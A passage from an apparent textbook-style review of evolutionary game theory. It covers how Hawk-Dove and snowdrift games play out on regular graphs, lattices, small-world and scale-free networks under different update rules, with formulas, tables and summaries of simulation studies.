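The calculations above account only for how assortment changes whom an animal meets. But if relatives meet because offspring settle near their parents, they also compete for the same places to live. A Dove that leaves a prize to its neighbour helps that neighbour produce offspring, and those offspring may take the Dove's place. This competition may cancel the benefit of assortment, depending on how places become free and who can fill them.

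Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, worked this out for populations in which every individual has the same number of neighbours, k. A graph here is a network of points joined by links. Each individual occupies a point, plays the game with all k neighbours and adds up the payoffs. There are three ways for one individual to replace another:

- Birth-death: an individual from anywhere in the population reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour.
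- Death-birth: a random individual dies, and its neighbours compete for the empty place with probabilities proportional to their fitness.
- Imitation: a random individual reconsiders its strategy, and either keeps it or copies a neighbour, again with probabilities proportional to fitness.

They also considered a fourth rule, pairwise comparison, in which an individual looks at one random neighbour and copies it with a probability that increases with the neighbour's payoff advantage. This rule leads to the same equation as birth-death.

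The analysis assumes that the graph is infinitely large and that selection is weak. Fitness is 1 − w + w times the payoff, with w close to zero, so the game only slightly affects who reproduces. The analysis also uses pair approximation, which assumes that the types of an individual's neighbours depend on its own type but not directly on the types of individuals two steps away. This works well on random networks, where short loops are rare, but is less suitable for a chessboard-like grid, where an individual's neighbours are often neighbours of each other.

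### How much neighbours resemble each other

Under weak selection, the resemblance between neighbours arises almost entirely from reproduction, so we can calculate it without using the payoffs. Take two neighbours, A and B, and suppose that A has just been replaced by a copy of one of its k neighbours. With probability 1/k, the parent was B, and A and B certainly match. Otherwise the parent was another neighbour of A, two steps from B, and the resemblance across two steps is a × a. When resemblance no longer changes,

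a = 1/k + ((k − 1)/k)a².

One solution is a = 1, a population of only one type. The other is

a = 1/(k − 1).

With eight neighbours, a is 1/7. If assortment were the only effect, the formula for fixed types would give a Hawk share of V/C − 1/(k − 2), or 17% in the running example.

### Who competes with whom

Suppose that k = 8 and a third of the population are Hawks, which would be the equilibrium under random meeting. The share of Hawks changes only when a Hawk and a Dove compete for a place, so we can see the effect of competition by comparing the payoffs of two such rivals.

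Under the birth-death rule, the rivals are neighbours, and each has seven other neighbours. On average, the Hawk's seven include three Hawks and four Doves, and the Dove's seven include two Hawks and five Doves. From these, the Hawk earns 3 × (−2) + 4 × 2 = 2, and the Dove earns 5 × 1 = 5. The rivals also play each other, which gives the Hawk 2 and the Dove 0. The Hawk's total is 4 and the Dove's is 5, so the Hawk is behind by only 1.

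Under the death-birth rule, a Hawk and a Dove compete for the empty place between them. Their seven other contests give the Hawk 2 and the Dove 5, as before, but the eighth was against the individual that died. In the cases that matter, this individual was a Hawk with probability 3/8 and a Dove with probability 5/8, so the contest gave the Hawk 0.5 on average and the Dove about 0.63. The Hawk's total of 2.5 is 3.1 below the Dove's 5.6, and the share of Hawks falls much further before the payoffs balance.

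Hauert explains the difference in the same way for cooperation in general. In the birth-death process, a cooperator has directly contributed to the fitness of the defector it competes with. In the death-birth process, the competitors are usually not neighbours, so the cooperator's help mostly goes to others. Imitation falls between these two processes because the individual that reconsiders its strategy is also one of the candidates, so some comparisons are between neighbours and others are between individuals that only share a neighbour.

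### The Hawk share under each rule

Ohtsuki and Nowak found that the average shares on such a graph follow the ordinary replicator equation with an adjusted payoff table. For two strategies, the adjustment amounts to adding one constant term to the difference between their payoffs. In the Hawk-Dove game,

Hawk's payoff − Dove's payoff = (V − Cx)/2 + (mV − C)/(2(k − 2)),

where m is 2 under birth-death, 2/(k + 1) under death-birth and 6/(k + 3) under imitation. The part with −C is the disadvantage of Hawks from meeting each other more often, and the part with mV is what they gain at the expense of their rivals. Setting the whole expression to zero gives the equilibrium shares:

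Birth-death: x = (kV/C − 1)/(k − 2)

Death-birth: x = (k(k − 1)V/C − (k + 1))/((k + 1)(k − 2))

Imitation: x = (k(k + 1)V/C − (k + 3))/((k + 3)(k − 2))

Hawks disappear if a formula gives a number below 0, and Doves disappear if it gives a number above 1. The table shows the results for eight neighbours.

| V/C | Random meeting | Birth-death | Death-birth | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
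| 0.20 | 20% | 10% | 4% | 5% |
| 0.33 | 33% | 28% | 18% | 20% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 35% | 38% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 90% | 66% | 71% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 100% | 77% | 82% |

Under birth-death updating, the two parts of the extra term cancel when V is half of C, whatever the number of neighbours, so the predicted share of Hawks is V/C. The share is below V/C when V is lower and above it when V is higher. With eight neighbours, Doves die out once V/C reaches 7/8, whereas with random meeting they persist until it reaches 1.

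Death-birth and imitation updating reduce the share of Hawks whenever the injury C exceeds the prize V. With eight neighbours, some Doves survive even when V is slightly larger than C, up to V/C = 1.125 under death-birth and 1.07 under imitation, although the game then has the payoff order of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Ohtsuki and Nowak give a similar example with three neighbours and payoffs T = 8, R = 5, P = 1 and S = 0, in which half of the population cooperates under death-birth updating.

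The number of neighbours matters most when it is small. The next table uses the running example, with V/C = 1/3.

| Neighbours | Birth-death | Death-birth | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 22% | 4% | 8% |
| 8 | 28% | 18% | 20% |
| 20 | 31% | 28% | 28% |
| 100 | 33% | 32% | 32% |

With 100 neighbours, the predicted share of hawks is within about one percentage point of V/C, because an animal's neighbours are then nearly a random sample of the population.

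According to *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* (Cassese, 2018), Hawks vanish when C/V exceeds k under birth-death updating, k(k − 1)/(k + 1) under death-birth and k(k + 1)/(k + 3) under imitation. With eight neighbours, these thresholds are 8, 6.2 and 6.5. The formulas above reach zero at the same thresholds, which also match those Ohtsuki and Nowak published for the snowdrift game once b and c are converted into V and C. The conversion is valid because everyone has the same number of neighbours.

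Cassese also concludes that imitation favours Doves more than the other rules do, but this contradicts the paper's own thresholds, by which Hawks disappear most easily under death-birth. The paper extends the equation to networks of communities with different numbers of neighbours, where Hawks disappear under birth-death whenever C/V exceeds the average number of neighbours.

### Mixers on a graph

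The same equation can describe competition between two kinds of mixers. If we look for a probability of playing Hawk that no rare mutant can improve on, we get

- V/C under birth-death,
- (V/C)(k − 1)/(k + 1) under death-birth,
- (V/C)(k + 1)/(k + 3) under imitation.

With eight neighbours, the running example gives hawk shares of 33%, 26% and 27%. All three are higher than the shares for fixed types, as they were without local competition.

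Under birth-death, the result is the same as under random meeting. Neighbours resemble each other, which favours restraint, but they are also rivals, which favours aggression, and for mixers the two effects cancel. The other two results match the earlier formula for relatives with a = 1/k and a = 1/(k + 2). With eight neighbours under death-birth, a = 1/8, so mixers should treat each other as cousins who did not compete for places would.

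The same numbers appear in the Prisoner's Dilemma in which a cooperator gives up c so that its partner gains b. Ohtsuki and Nowak found that cooperators win on a graph if b/c exceeds k under death-birth or k + 2 under imitation, and that they always lose under birth-death. Equivalently, cooperators win if b multiplied by 1/k, 1/(k + 2) or zero, respectively, exceeds c.

### What weak selection leaves out

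Weak selection makes the calculation possible because copying quickly establishes how much neighbours resemble each other, while the game changes the overall shares slowly. When contests have a large effect on reproduction, the game also affects who ends up next to whom. A Hawk does best surrounded by Doves, and a Dove among Hawks does better than another Hawk would, so strong selection can break up groups of the same type. The actual assortment may then be far below 1/(k − 1).

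This matters for the Hawk-Dove game because C measures serious injury. The equation holds for any ratio of V to C, but only if both are small compared with the rest of an animal's reproductive success. It therefore suits frequent squabbles over minor prizes better than a fight that decides whether a male ever mates.

In a well-mixed infinite population, the strength of selection affects only how fast the population reaches equilibrium, but on a graph it can also change the equilibrium. When contests have little effect on fitness, chance can eliminate a type, so the equation applies only to populations large enough that even a slight difference in fitness outweighs chance.

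Ohtsuki and Nowak expected their equation to remain a good approximation for many games under stronger selection, but they did not prove it. In simulations with stronger selection, spatial structure can reduce cooperation in the snowdrift game. Ohtsuki and Nowak saw a qualitative match with their birth-death result, which also has more defectors than random meeting when V/C is above one half, but they considered a numerical comparison difficult. In *Evolutionary Dynamics*, Hauert describes spatial structure as mostly harmful to cooperation in this game, whereas the weak-selection equation predicts a benefit under both death-birth and imitation updating.

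## Simulations on lattices and small-world networks

The formulas for animals that interact with their neighbours may not hold when contests strongly affect reproduction, so researchers simulate each individual instead. Two well-known simulation studies of the Hawk-Dove game reached opposite conclusions about whether these animals are more peaceful than animals that meet at random.

### Two lattices, two answers

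In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May showed that cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma, who die out when players meet at random, can survive on a lattice. Timothy Killingback and Michael Doebeli applied this approach to the Hawk-Dove game in 1996. Their players interacted only with their nearest neighbours on a two-dimensional lattice. All players updated simultaneously, each copying the strategy of the highest earner among itself and its neighbours. The share of Doves was often higher than the 1 − V/C expected when players meet at random, which suggested that interacting only with neighbours makes animals more peaceful.

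In 2004 Christoph Hauert and Doebeli reached a different conclusion in *Spatial structure often inhibits the evolution of cooperation in the snowdrift game*. They simulated 10,000 players with V/C between 0 and 1. Hauert's online companion to the paper, EvoLudo's *Cooperation in structured populations*, lets readers rerun the simulations on lattices with three, four, six or eight neighbours per site. When a site is updated, its occupant competes for it with all the neighbours. A neighbour that earns more than the occupant takes over the site with a probability equal to its payoff advantage divided by T − P, the largest possible difference.

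Under this rule, Doves were often rarer than expected under random meeting, and they died out when V/C was high. According to EvoLudo, this holds for every type of lattice, and updating all sites together or one at a time gives qualitatively the same result.

### Five networks and three rules

The two studies differed in their update rules as well as their results. Tomassini, Luthi and Giacobini (2006), in *Hawks and Doves on Small-World Networks*, therefore tested several rules on the same networks. They placed 2,500 players on a 50 by 50 lattice whose opposite edges join up, so that everyone has eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones.

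Tomassini and colleagues then replaced each link in the lattice, with a fixed probability, by a link between two random players. A probability of 100% gives a random graph. A probability of 1%, 5% or 10% gives a small-world network, in which a few links are enough to get from any player to any other, but most of a player's neighbours are still near each other. The researchers regarded these networks only as a first approximation to human social networks, and thought a pure lattice realistic mainly for plants and territorial animals.

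Each simulation began with 50% Doves, ran for 5,000 steps, and was repeated 50 times for each network and update rule. Runs that started with 10% or 90% Doves ended in much the same way. The table describes the three update rules and their results on the lattice.

| Rule | How a player updates | Doves on the lattice, compared with 1 − V/C |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff difference | Looks at one random neighbour and, if that neighbour earns more, copies it with a probability proportional to the difference | Fewer over most of the range, and none above a V/C of about 0.8 |
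| Proportional | Keeps its own strategy or copies a neighbour's, with probabilities proportional to their payoffs | More at low and medium V/C, fewer at high V/C |
| Best neighbour | Copies the highest earner among itself and its neighbours | More if everyone updates at once, with sudden jumps as V/C changes |

Hauert and Doebeli's result thus came from copying by payoff difference, and Killingback and Doebeli's from copying the best neighbour. Hauert and Doebeli had also found more Doves with the best-neighbour rule, but reported this only in their supplementary material. The two studies' lattice results were therefore consistent, but the studies differed in which update rule they treated as the normal case.

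The proportional rule is the imitation rule from the previous section. With eight neighbours, the weak-selection formula for that rule predicts more Doves than under random meeting whenever V is less than C. On the lattice, Doves were more common than under random meeting only for low and medium V/C. More tightly knit networks had a larger share of whichever type was the majority on the random graph.

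Part of the disagreement with the formula may come from stronger selection. Payoffs can be negative, so Tomassini and colleagues added C to each payoff before comparing them. The highest possible payoff is then V + C and the lowest is (V + C)/2, so the best-placed player is at most twice as likely to be copied as the worst-placed one. This selection is weaker than copying the best neighbour, but stronger than the nearly neutral copying that the formula assumes. The lattice's many short loops, which the formula leaves out, may also contribute to the disagreement.

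### What to compare a simulation with

Tomassini and colleagues drew the line 1 − V/C in their graphs but warned against expecting the simulations to fit it. One reason is that 2,500 players with fixed neighbours are not a large well-mixed population. Even on the random graph, each player keeps meeting the same eight or so others. Under the payoff-difference rule, the random graph had more Hawks than the line predicts, though fewer than the lattice.

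The other reason is that an update rule can shift the balance by itself, although the payoff-difference rule does not. Under this rule, when a Hawk and a Dove compare payoffs, the player with the lower payoff switches to the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. The expected change in the number of Hawks is therefore proportional to the Hawk's payoff minus the Dove's, so lucky and unlucky contests average out. If opponents were drawn at random each time, a large population would settle at V/C. Any large gap between the line and a simulation with this rule therefore comes from the fixed neighbours.

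The best-neighbour rule has no such link to V/C. If every player could see all the others, they would all copy the same top earner, and the other type would vanish in one step. If each player met only a few random opponents, the top earner would often be a Hawk that happened to meet many Doves, because a Hawk's payoff depends more on its opponents than a Dove's does.

Under the proportional rule, that variability works slightly against Hawks. A player's chance of being copied is its payoff divided by the total in the neighbourhood. A lucky Hawk raises the total as well as its own payoff, so it gains less from good luck than it loses from equally bad luck. In a large population where each payoff averages over many random opponents, this effect disappears and the equilibrium share of Hawks returns to V/C.

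### Why Doves vanish from the lattice

Under the payoff-difference rule, Doves died out on the lattice at V/C of about 0.8 but survived on the random graph. Tomassini and colleagues explained this by looking at the last few Doves in a population of Hawks. If V = 8 and C = 10, V/C is 0.8 and two Hawks lose 1 each on average when they fight. The table gives the average payoff per contest to players with eight neighbours.

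| Player | Hawk neighbours | Dove neighbours | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove on its own | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Hawk that touches one Dove | 7 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Dove in a pair | 7 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Hawk that touches both Doves of a pair | 6 | 2 | 1.25 |

On any network where a lone Dove has eight Hawk neighbours, it earns less than they do when V/C exceeds 7/9 (about 0.78), so it can only turn into a Hawk.

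Two neighbouring Doves can do better, because each gets half a prize from the other. Each earns more than a Hawk that touches only one of them, so that Hawk may become a Dove. But a Hawk that touches both Doves takes two whole prizes and earns more than either Dove. Whether the pair grows or shrinks depends on how many Hawks of each kind surround it.

On the lattice, two Doves side by side have four neighbours in common, and two that touch diagonally have two. The average is three, so a Dove in a pair typically has three Hawk neighbours that also touch its partner and four that do not. When players update one at a time, the chance that the Dove converts one of the four is proportional to 4(7C − 8V). The chance that one of the three converts the Dove is proportional to 3(9V − 6C). The two are equal at

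V/C = 46/59, or about 0.78.

Above this value, the pair is more likely to lose a member than to gain one. In the example, loss is one and a half times as likely as growth. The same calculation gives a threshold of 0.75 for Doves side by side and 0.81 for Doves that touch diagonally. If all players update together, the average threshold is almost the same, about 0.775.

On the random graph, two linked players almost never share another neighbour, so two linked Doves almost never face the same Hawk. Such a pair can survive until V/C reaches 7/8, which is why a few Doves remain when V/C is between about 0.78 and 0.875.

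The clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of a player's neighbours that are linked to each other. It is 3/7 on the lattice, about 0.003 on the random graph, and close to the lattice value in the small-world networks. With 10% of the links replaced, roughly three quarters of the lattice's triangles remain, since each of a triangle's three links survives with a probability of 0.9. Doves disappeared from the small-world networks as they did from the lattice, although the distances between players were much shorter. Clustering therefore seems to matter more than distance for the survival of Doves.

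The argument considers only one or two Doves with no others nearby. It identifies the value of V/C at which the last Doves disappear, but it doesn't explain why Doves are already too rare at lower values.

### When Hawks are rare

When V/C is low, the lattice reduces the number of Hawks. A single Hawk among Doves earns V in every contest, at least twice what any Dove averages, so one of its neighbours soon copies it. The two Hawks now fight each other, and each averages (15V − C)/16. A Dove that touches both of them averages 6V/16, which is more than either Hawk earns if V/C is below 1/9. The pair then shrinks back to one Hawk, another neighbour copies it, and the cycle repeats.

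If players update one at a time, pairs of Hawks wander across the lattice, collide and merge until only a few Hawks are left. If players update together, both Hawks of a pair can disappear in the same step, and Hawks eventually die out. When V/C is 0.1, a tenth of a well-mixed population would play Hawk, but almost none do on the lattice.

### Why timing matters

With the best-neighbour rule, whether Hawks can spread from a small start depends on the timing of updates. In the running example, with V = 2 and C = 6, a single Hawk on a lattice of Doves earns 2 per contest and every Dove earns at most 1. If everyone updates together, all eight neighbours copy the Hawk, producing a block of nine Hawks. Most of their contests are now fights. The corner Hawks earn 0.5, the others on the edge −0.5 and the one in the centre −2, while the Doves just outside the block earn between 0.6 and 0.9. In the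 next step, the eight outer Hawks copy those Doves. The centre Hawk has no Dove neighbour to copy, so it stays a Hawk and the cycle repeats.

The number of Hawks never exceeds nine, although random meeting predicts that one third of the population will be Hawks. The same cycle occurs whenever V/C is below 3/7 and no other Hawks are nearby. But if players update one at a time, the first two Hawks in the running example each earn 1.5, more than any Dove, and the group keeps growing. The success of Doves in Killingback and Doebeli's simulations therefore depended partly on all players updating at once, which few animal populations do.

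Tomassini and colleagues saw a similar overshoot at V/C = 0.7. When all players copied their best neighbour at the same time, the share of Doves dropped suddenly at the start, then recovered and fluctuated less and less. Doves did not die out in any of these runs. Under the other two rules, their share simply declined to its final level.

Synchrony had the opposite effect under the proportional rule, which gave more Doves when players updated one at a time. Tomassini and colleagues explain that a Dove copied by a neighbour gains a partner, and both earn more, while a Hawk copied by a neighbour gains an opponent, and both earn less. If everyone updates together, a Dove may become a Hawk in the same step that its neighbour copies it, which removes the benefit.

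The timing of updates also matters when individuals mix the two behaviours. In one EvoLudo lattice model, each player inherits a probability of cooperating, which mutations change slightly. With synchronous updating, players cooperated about 10% of the time in a game where random meeting gives 30%. With the same payoffs and updating one site at a time, cooperation rose above 30%. Both results assume that neighbours interact so often that their payoffs average out. If each payoff depends on a single contest, chance removes the resemblance between neighbours and the outcome is the same as in a well-mixed population.

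### Branches instead of clusters

At intermediate values of V/C, Doves survive on the lattice but usually make up less than 1 − V/C of the population. Fu, Nowak and Hauert (2010), in *Invasion and expansion of cooperators in lattice populations*, tried to explain this by the shapes that cooperators form. They placed a small square of cooperators, such as five by five, in a lattice of defectors and let the population evolve in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the snowdrift game. Each player had eight neighbours, and players updated one at a time, copying a neighbour based on the difference in their payoffs.

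When the cost of cooperation was low, cooperators grew into a single large cluster in both games. At higher costs, the cluster split into compact islands in the Prisoner's Dilemma and into thin, branching threads in the snowdrift game. Close to the point of extinction, an island in the Prisoner's Dilemma needed about 60 members to survive. In the snowdrift game, a single cooperator could survive as long as V/C was below 7/9, so the size of the initial cluster did not affect whether cooperators could spread.

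Fu and colleagues measured these shapes by counting links. If I is the number of links inside a cluster and O the number of links from it to defectors, then

g = (2I − O)/(2I + O).

The measure g compares cooperators' neighbours with an even split between cooperators and defectors, whereas the assortment a used earlier compares a player's neighbours with the whole population. It is 1 if cooperators touch only cooperators and −1 for a cooperator on its own. A pair has g = −0.75, a long straight diagonal line about −0.5 and a five-by-five square 0.44. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, g stayed above 0.5 for as long as cooperators survived, so they had on average more than three times as many cooperators as defectors for neighbours. In the snowdrift game, g fell below zero once V/C exceeded about 0.32, so cooperators then mostly touched defectors.

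The threads follow from the payoffs. With V/C = 1/2, a Hawk with two Doves among its eight neighbours averages −V/8, less than any Dove can earn. A Hawk with five Dove neighbours averages 7V/16, as much as a Dove with seven. Doves therefore spread where they are scarce and lose ground to Hawks where they are crowded. EvoLudo shows this with a broad stripe of cooperators (Doves) between two areas of defectors (Hawks). The stripe at first holds and grows branches into the defectors' territory, but once its edge is irregular, defectors enter and reduce it to a skeleton.

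In *Cooperate with thy neighbour?*, a commentary published alongside Hauert and Doebeli's paper, Taylor and Day (2004) explained that compact clusters protect the cooperators inside them from exploitation, whereas fingers leave cooperators exposed. They found the transition from one shape to the other perplexing. Doebeli and Hauert's 2005 review stated that cooperation must be directed at other cooperators more often than the population average would suggest, a general condition that spatial structure often fails to meet in the snowdrift game.

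The effect on the level of cooperation depended on V/C. Fu and colleagues found that

- below about 0.1, nearly everyone cooperated,
- from 0.1 to 0.78, cooperation was lower than under random meeting, often by more than ten percentage points, and it fell faster from about 0.68,
- above 0.78, no cooperators survived.

A different way of choosing whom to copy can remove most of this loss. In 2006, Hauert compared three rules on a lattice of 10,000 players who interacted in groups of five. They played a generalised snowdrift game in which each additional cooperator adds less to the common benefit than the last. Three settings were chosen so that random grouping would give equal numbers of cooperators and defectors. Under a payoff-difference rule, the lattice lowered the share of cooperators to about a third when only the first cooperator's contribution counted, left it unchanged at an intermediate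 setting and raised it strongly when later contributions counted almost as much as the first. Under birth-death and death-birth updating, the lattice raised the share in all three. Across all the settings tried, the harm from the lattice almost vanished under death-birth updating, also the most favourable rule for Doves in the weak-selection formulas.

Fu and colleagues suggest that biologists could use the shapes to identify which game a population of microbes is playing. Compact patches of cooperators would indicate a Prisoner's Dilemma, and threads a snowdrift game. In their simulations, the same shapes also appeared under another rule, in which players sometimes copy a neighbour that earns less. But both rules involve copying, and the patterns look different if individuals change their behaviour in another way.

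### Choosing the best reply

A player that copies its neighbours can adopt only what one of them already does, so a behaviour that dies out in one area can return only from outside. People, and perhaps some animals, can instead work out which behaviour would give the highest payoff against their current neighbours. Choosing that behaviour is called myopic best response because it ignores how the neighbours will react.

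A player's best response is to play Hawk if the share of Hawks among its neighbours is below V/C and Dove if it is above. A player surrounded by Hawks therefore becomes a Dove at any V/C below 1, so Doves can't die out. With eight neighbours and V/C above 7/8, the population stops changing when every Dove has only Hawk neighbours and every Hawk has at least one Dove neighbour. Doves then make up between a ninth and a quarter of the population, whereas they would make up less than an eighth under random meeting and disappear under copying by payoff difference. By the same reasoning with the roles reversed, Hawks keep at least a ninth of the population when V/C is below 1/8, where copying nearly eliminates them.

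This fits what M. Sysi-Aho and colleagues found when they simulated such players in 2005. According to the summary in Takesue's *Myopic Best Response as a Double-Edged Mechanism in Networked Social Dilemmas* (2026), the lattice could raise or lower cooperation depending on the payoffs, and cooperation persisted even under harsh conditions.

On a lattice where each player has four neighbours, best-responding players tend to form a checkerboard of Hawks and Doves. Every Hawk then has only Dove neighbours and every Dove only Hawk neighbours, so nobody gains by switching, whatever V/C is. Half of the population plays Hawk, but no contest turns into a fight, and the average payoff is V/2, the same as if everyone played Dove. Position on the lattice settles each contest, as ownership does under the Bourgeois rule, but the same players lose every time.

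Takesue added a third option to the snowdrift game, a private solution in which a player solves the problem alone and gets a fixed payoff. Two cooperators each pay c for a benefit b, a lone cooperator pays 2c, and the private solution costs between c and 2c. On a lattice where each player has four neighbours, cooperation usually appeared only if b was above 7c/3 and the private solution cost more than 7c/4.

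Both numbers follow from the payoffs of a player with exactly one cooperating neighbour. Over its four games, it gets 4b − 7c by cooperating, b by defecting, and 4(b − private cost) by solving the problem alone. Cooperating is best only if both conditions hold. (When b is above 3c, cooperation can also survive at a lower private cost.) With eight neighbours, the thresholds are 15c/7 for b and 15c/8 for the private cost. Having fewer neighbours therefore lets cooperation survive at a lower private cost but requires a larger benefit. In an earlier study of the same game with players who copied others, networks widened the range in which cooperation survived.

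Takesue also notes that players who learn by reinforcement, repeating what has worked for them, often form compact clusters of cooperators. A compact cluster is therefore not enough to identify a Prisoner's Dilemma without knowing how players update their strategies.

### Hawks that move faster

Individuals in all these models stay in place. *Pattern Formation in Agent-Based and PDE Models for Evolutionary Games* simulates Hawks and Doves that move at random along a row of 100 patches, meet at random within each patch, and reproduce or die according to their payoffs and the crowding there. With V = 4 and C = 6, each patch should hold about 444 Hawks and 222 Doves, and on average it did when both types moved at similar speeds.

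When Hawks moved more than about 50 times as fast as Doves, the population split into crowded and sparse areas, and both types earned more on average and became more numerous. The split starts when a patch happens to have a few extra Doves. Doves there meet fewer Hawks, so they earn more and multiply. The extra Doves also feed more Hawks, but these soon scatter to other patches instead of building up there.

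Random movement alone can produce a pattern only if C is less than 2V. Otherwise, an extra Dove harms the other Doves more by crowding them than it helps them by being peaceful. In the running example, C is three times V, so random movement alone would not produce a pattern, however fast the Hawks were.

The benefit also depends on random movement. In another set of simulations, both types moved at the same rate but preferred patches where their own type earned more. Patterns formed again when Doves were much more sensitive to these differences than Hawks, but the average payoff of both types fell below the level without patterns, and Hawks did much worse than Doves.

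### Signals between neighbours

Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour (2026), in *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, let players treat neighbours differently. Each player sends one of 100 signals, which have no fixed meaning and differ in cost, and inherits a rule for whether to cooperate with senders of each signal. The snowdrift game's payoffs were T = 5, R = 3, S = 1 and P = 0, which are the Hawk-Dove payoffs for V = 4 and C = 6 with 1 added to each.

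In a well-mixed population, a signal spread as long as it induced others to cooperate, but lost its value once defectors took it up. Most encounters were between a cooperator and a defector. On a 40 by 40 lattice with four neighbours, cooperation was substantially higher, with more mutual cooperation and less mutual defection. Abolhasani and colleagues contrast this with Hauert and Doebeli's result for the game without signals. They attribute the higher cooperation to neighbours coming to share an understanding of which signals deserve cooperation, which outsiders who don't send those signals are less able to exploit.

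The lattice may not account for the whole effect. Players on it had four contests per generation and added up the payoffs, while players in the well-mixed population had only one, so differences in payoff affected reproduction more strongly on the lattice. The update rule also differed from Hauert and Doebeli's. Each new player's parent came from the same site or one of the four next to it, with a probability that rose exponentially with payoff, and the whole population was replaced at once. Since the update rule alone can determine whether a lattice helps or harms Doves, the contrast with the 2004 result doesn't isolate the effect of signals.

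## Networks with hubs and networks whose links change

On the lattices described above, every player had the same number of neighbours. In many real networks a few individuals, called hubs, have far more contacts than everyone else. Simulations with hubs can end with no Hawks, even under conditions where Hawks would be a large majority if players met at random.

The usual model of such a network comes from Barabási and Albert. It starts with a few linked players and adds the others one at a time. Each newcomer links to a fixed number of existing players and is more likely to choose those that already have many links. This produces a scale-free network, in which the proportion of players with at least k links falls roughly as 1/k². If each newcomer makes two links in a network of 10,000 players, the average is four links per player, but about half the players have only two and about six have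 100 or more.

### Doves on scale-free networks

Santos and Pacheco simulated the Prisoner's Dilemma and the snowdrift game on scale-free networks in 2005. Cooperation dominated over the whole range of payoffs in both games, according to *Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?*, an early reply to their work. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations*, then compared networks with different degrees of inequality. They set R = 1 and P = 0. On this scale every Hawk-Dove game has

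T = 1 + V/C and S = 1 − V/C,

so the running example has T = 4/3 and S = 2/3.

The networks had 10,000 players with four links on average, and half of the players began as Doves. In each generation, everyone played once with each neighbour and added up the payoffs. Each player then looked at one random neighbour and, if that neighbour had earned more, copied it with a probability equal to

(difference in total payoff)/(kD),

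where k is the larger of the two players' numbers of links and D is the largest possible payoff difference in one contest. This is the payoff-difference rule, which usually left too few Doves on the lattice. Each population evolved for 10,000 generations, and the researchers then averaged the share of Doves over the next 1,000.

| Network | Result in the snowdrift game |
|---|---|
| Everyone linked to everyone | About the share that random meeting predicts |
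| Random, most players close to the average number of links | More Doves, with Hawks ahead only when T is high |
| Scale-free, with links shuffled at random | Doves dominate at every value of T |
| Scale-free, as built by the Barabási-Albert model | No Hawks left at any value of T |

Each player has the same number of links in both scale-free networks, which differ only in who links to whom. In the Barabási-Albert model, the oldest players become the hubs and tend to link to each other, so Dove hubs can support one another. Shuffling the links removes this pattern. The results were the same in populations of 100 and of 100,000.

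### Why a Dove hub lasts and a Hawk hub does not

In the running example, consider a hub with 50 links whose neighbours have four links each. The table shows the hub's total payoff.

| The hub's neighbours | Dove hub | Hawk hub |
|---|---|---|
| 50 Doves | 50.0 | 66.7 |
| 25 Doves and 25 Hawks | 41.7 | 33.3 |
| 50 Hawks | 33.3 | 0 |

A player with four links can earn at most 5.3, so at first the hub's neighbours tend to copy it, whatever it plays. If the hub is a Dove, being copied raises its payoff towards 50. If it is a Hawk, each Dove that copies it starts to fight back instead of yielding, which lowers the hub's payoff.

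Masuda, in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, explains that a Hawk hub eventually earns less than its poorly connected neighbours. In the paper's example, a Hawk hub with only two Dove neighbours left earns 2.7. If one of these Doves has three other Dove neighbours, that Dove earns 3.7, so the hub may copy it. The change tends to last because a Dove hub earns 33.3 even if all its neighbours are Hawks, and only another well-connected player earns enough to turn it back into a Hawk.

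### Being paid for having contacts

The hub is this secure largely because of an arbitrary choice of payoffs. With P = 0, a Dove gets 2/3 whenever a Hawk exploits it, so a Dove exploited 50 times accumulates a high payoff. In the original Hawk-Dove table, the same Dove gets 0.

Santos and colleagues stated that adding a constant to every payoff makes no difference under their copying rule, but Luthi, Tomassini and Pestelacci (2009), in *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics*, proved that it does when players have different numbers of links and add up their payoffs. If the hub already earns more, adding β to every payoff raises the probability that a neighbour copies it by

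β × (the hub's links − the neighbour's links)/(kD).

Once the original Hawk-Dove payoffs are divided by 3, adding 2/3 to each gives the payoffs with P = 0. This addition makes a player with four links 46 percentage points more likely to copy a hub with 50 links, whether the hub is a Hawk or a Dove.

With the original payoffs, again divided by 3, every entry in the table above is 33.3 lower. A Dove hub surrounded by Hawks then earns 0, and a Hawk neighbour whose other contacts are mostly Doves earns more, so the hub may switch back to Hawk.

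Luthi and colleagues corrected the problem by subtracting from each payoff the amount a player can guarantee itself whatever its opponent does. In the Hawk-Dove game, this is a Dove's payoff against a Hawk, so the correction restores the original payoff table, apart from its scale. They still found more cooperation on networks with very unequal numbers of links than would be expected if players met at random, so some of the hubs' effect remains.

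Masuda tested the objection by charging players a cost h for every contact. The simulations compared scale-free networks of 5,000 players, with eight links on average, with random networks in which everyone had exactly eight. On the equal networks the charge made no difference, and the share of Doves stayed close to 1 − V/C. On the scale-free networks, the outcome of the snowdrift game depended on h, measured in units of the cost of shovelling:

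- With h near zero or negative, there were more Doves than on the equal networks.
- With h around 1, this advantage disappeared.
- With h of about 2 or more, hubs lost so much that the players with few links did best. These players kept their initial strategies for a very long time, so the final share of Doves said little about the game.

At V/C = 1/3, Masuda's payoffs without a charge are T = 2, R = 3/2, S = 1 and P = 0. A charge of 1 turns them into 1, 1/2, 0 and −1, exactly half of the original Hawk-Dove payoffs. So in the running example, the hubs' advantage disappears at about the charge that turns the snowdrift game back into the textbook Hawk-Dove game. This is less favourable to Doves than Luthi and colleagues' result with the same correction. The two results are not directly comparable, though, because the papers scaled the copying probability differently, and Masuda's players all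 updated together while Luthi and colleagues' updated one at a time.

Averaging a player's payoffs over its contacts also removes the advantage of having many. A Dove hub surrounded by Doves then earns 1, but a Hawk linked only to that hub earns 4/3. The hub may copy this Hawk even though all its other neighbours are Doves.

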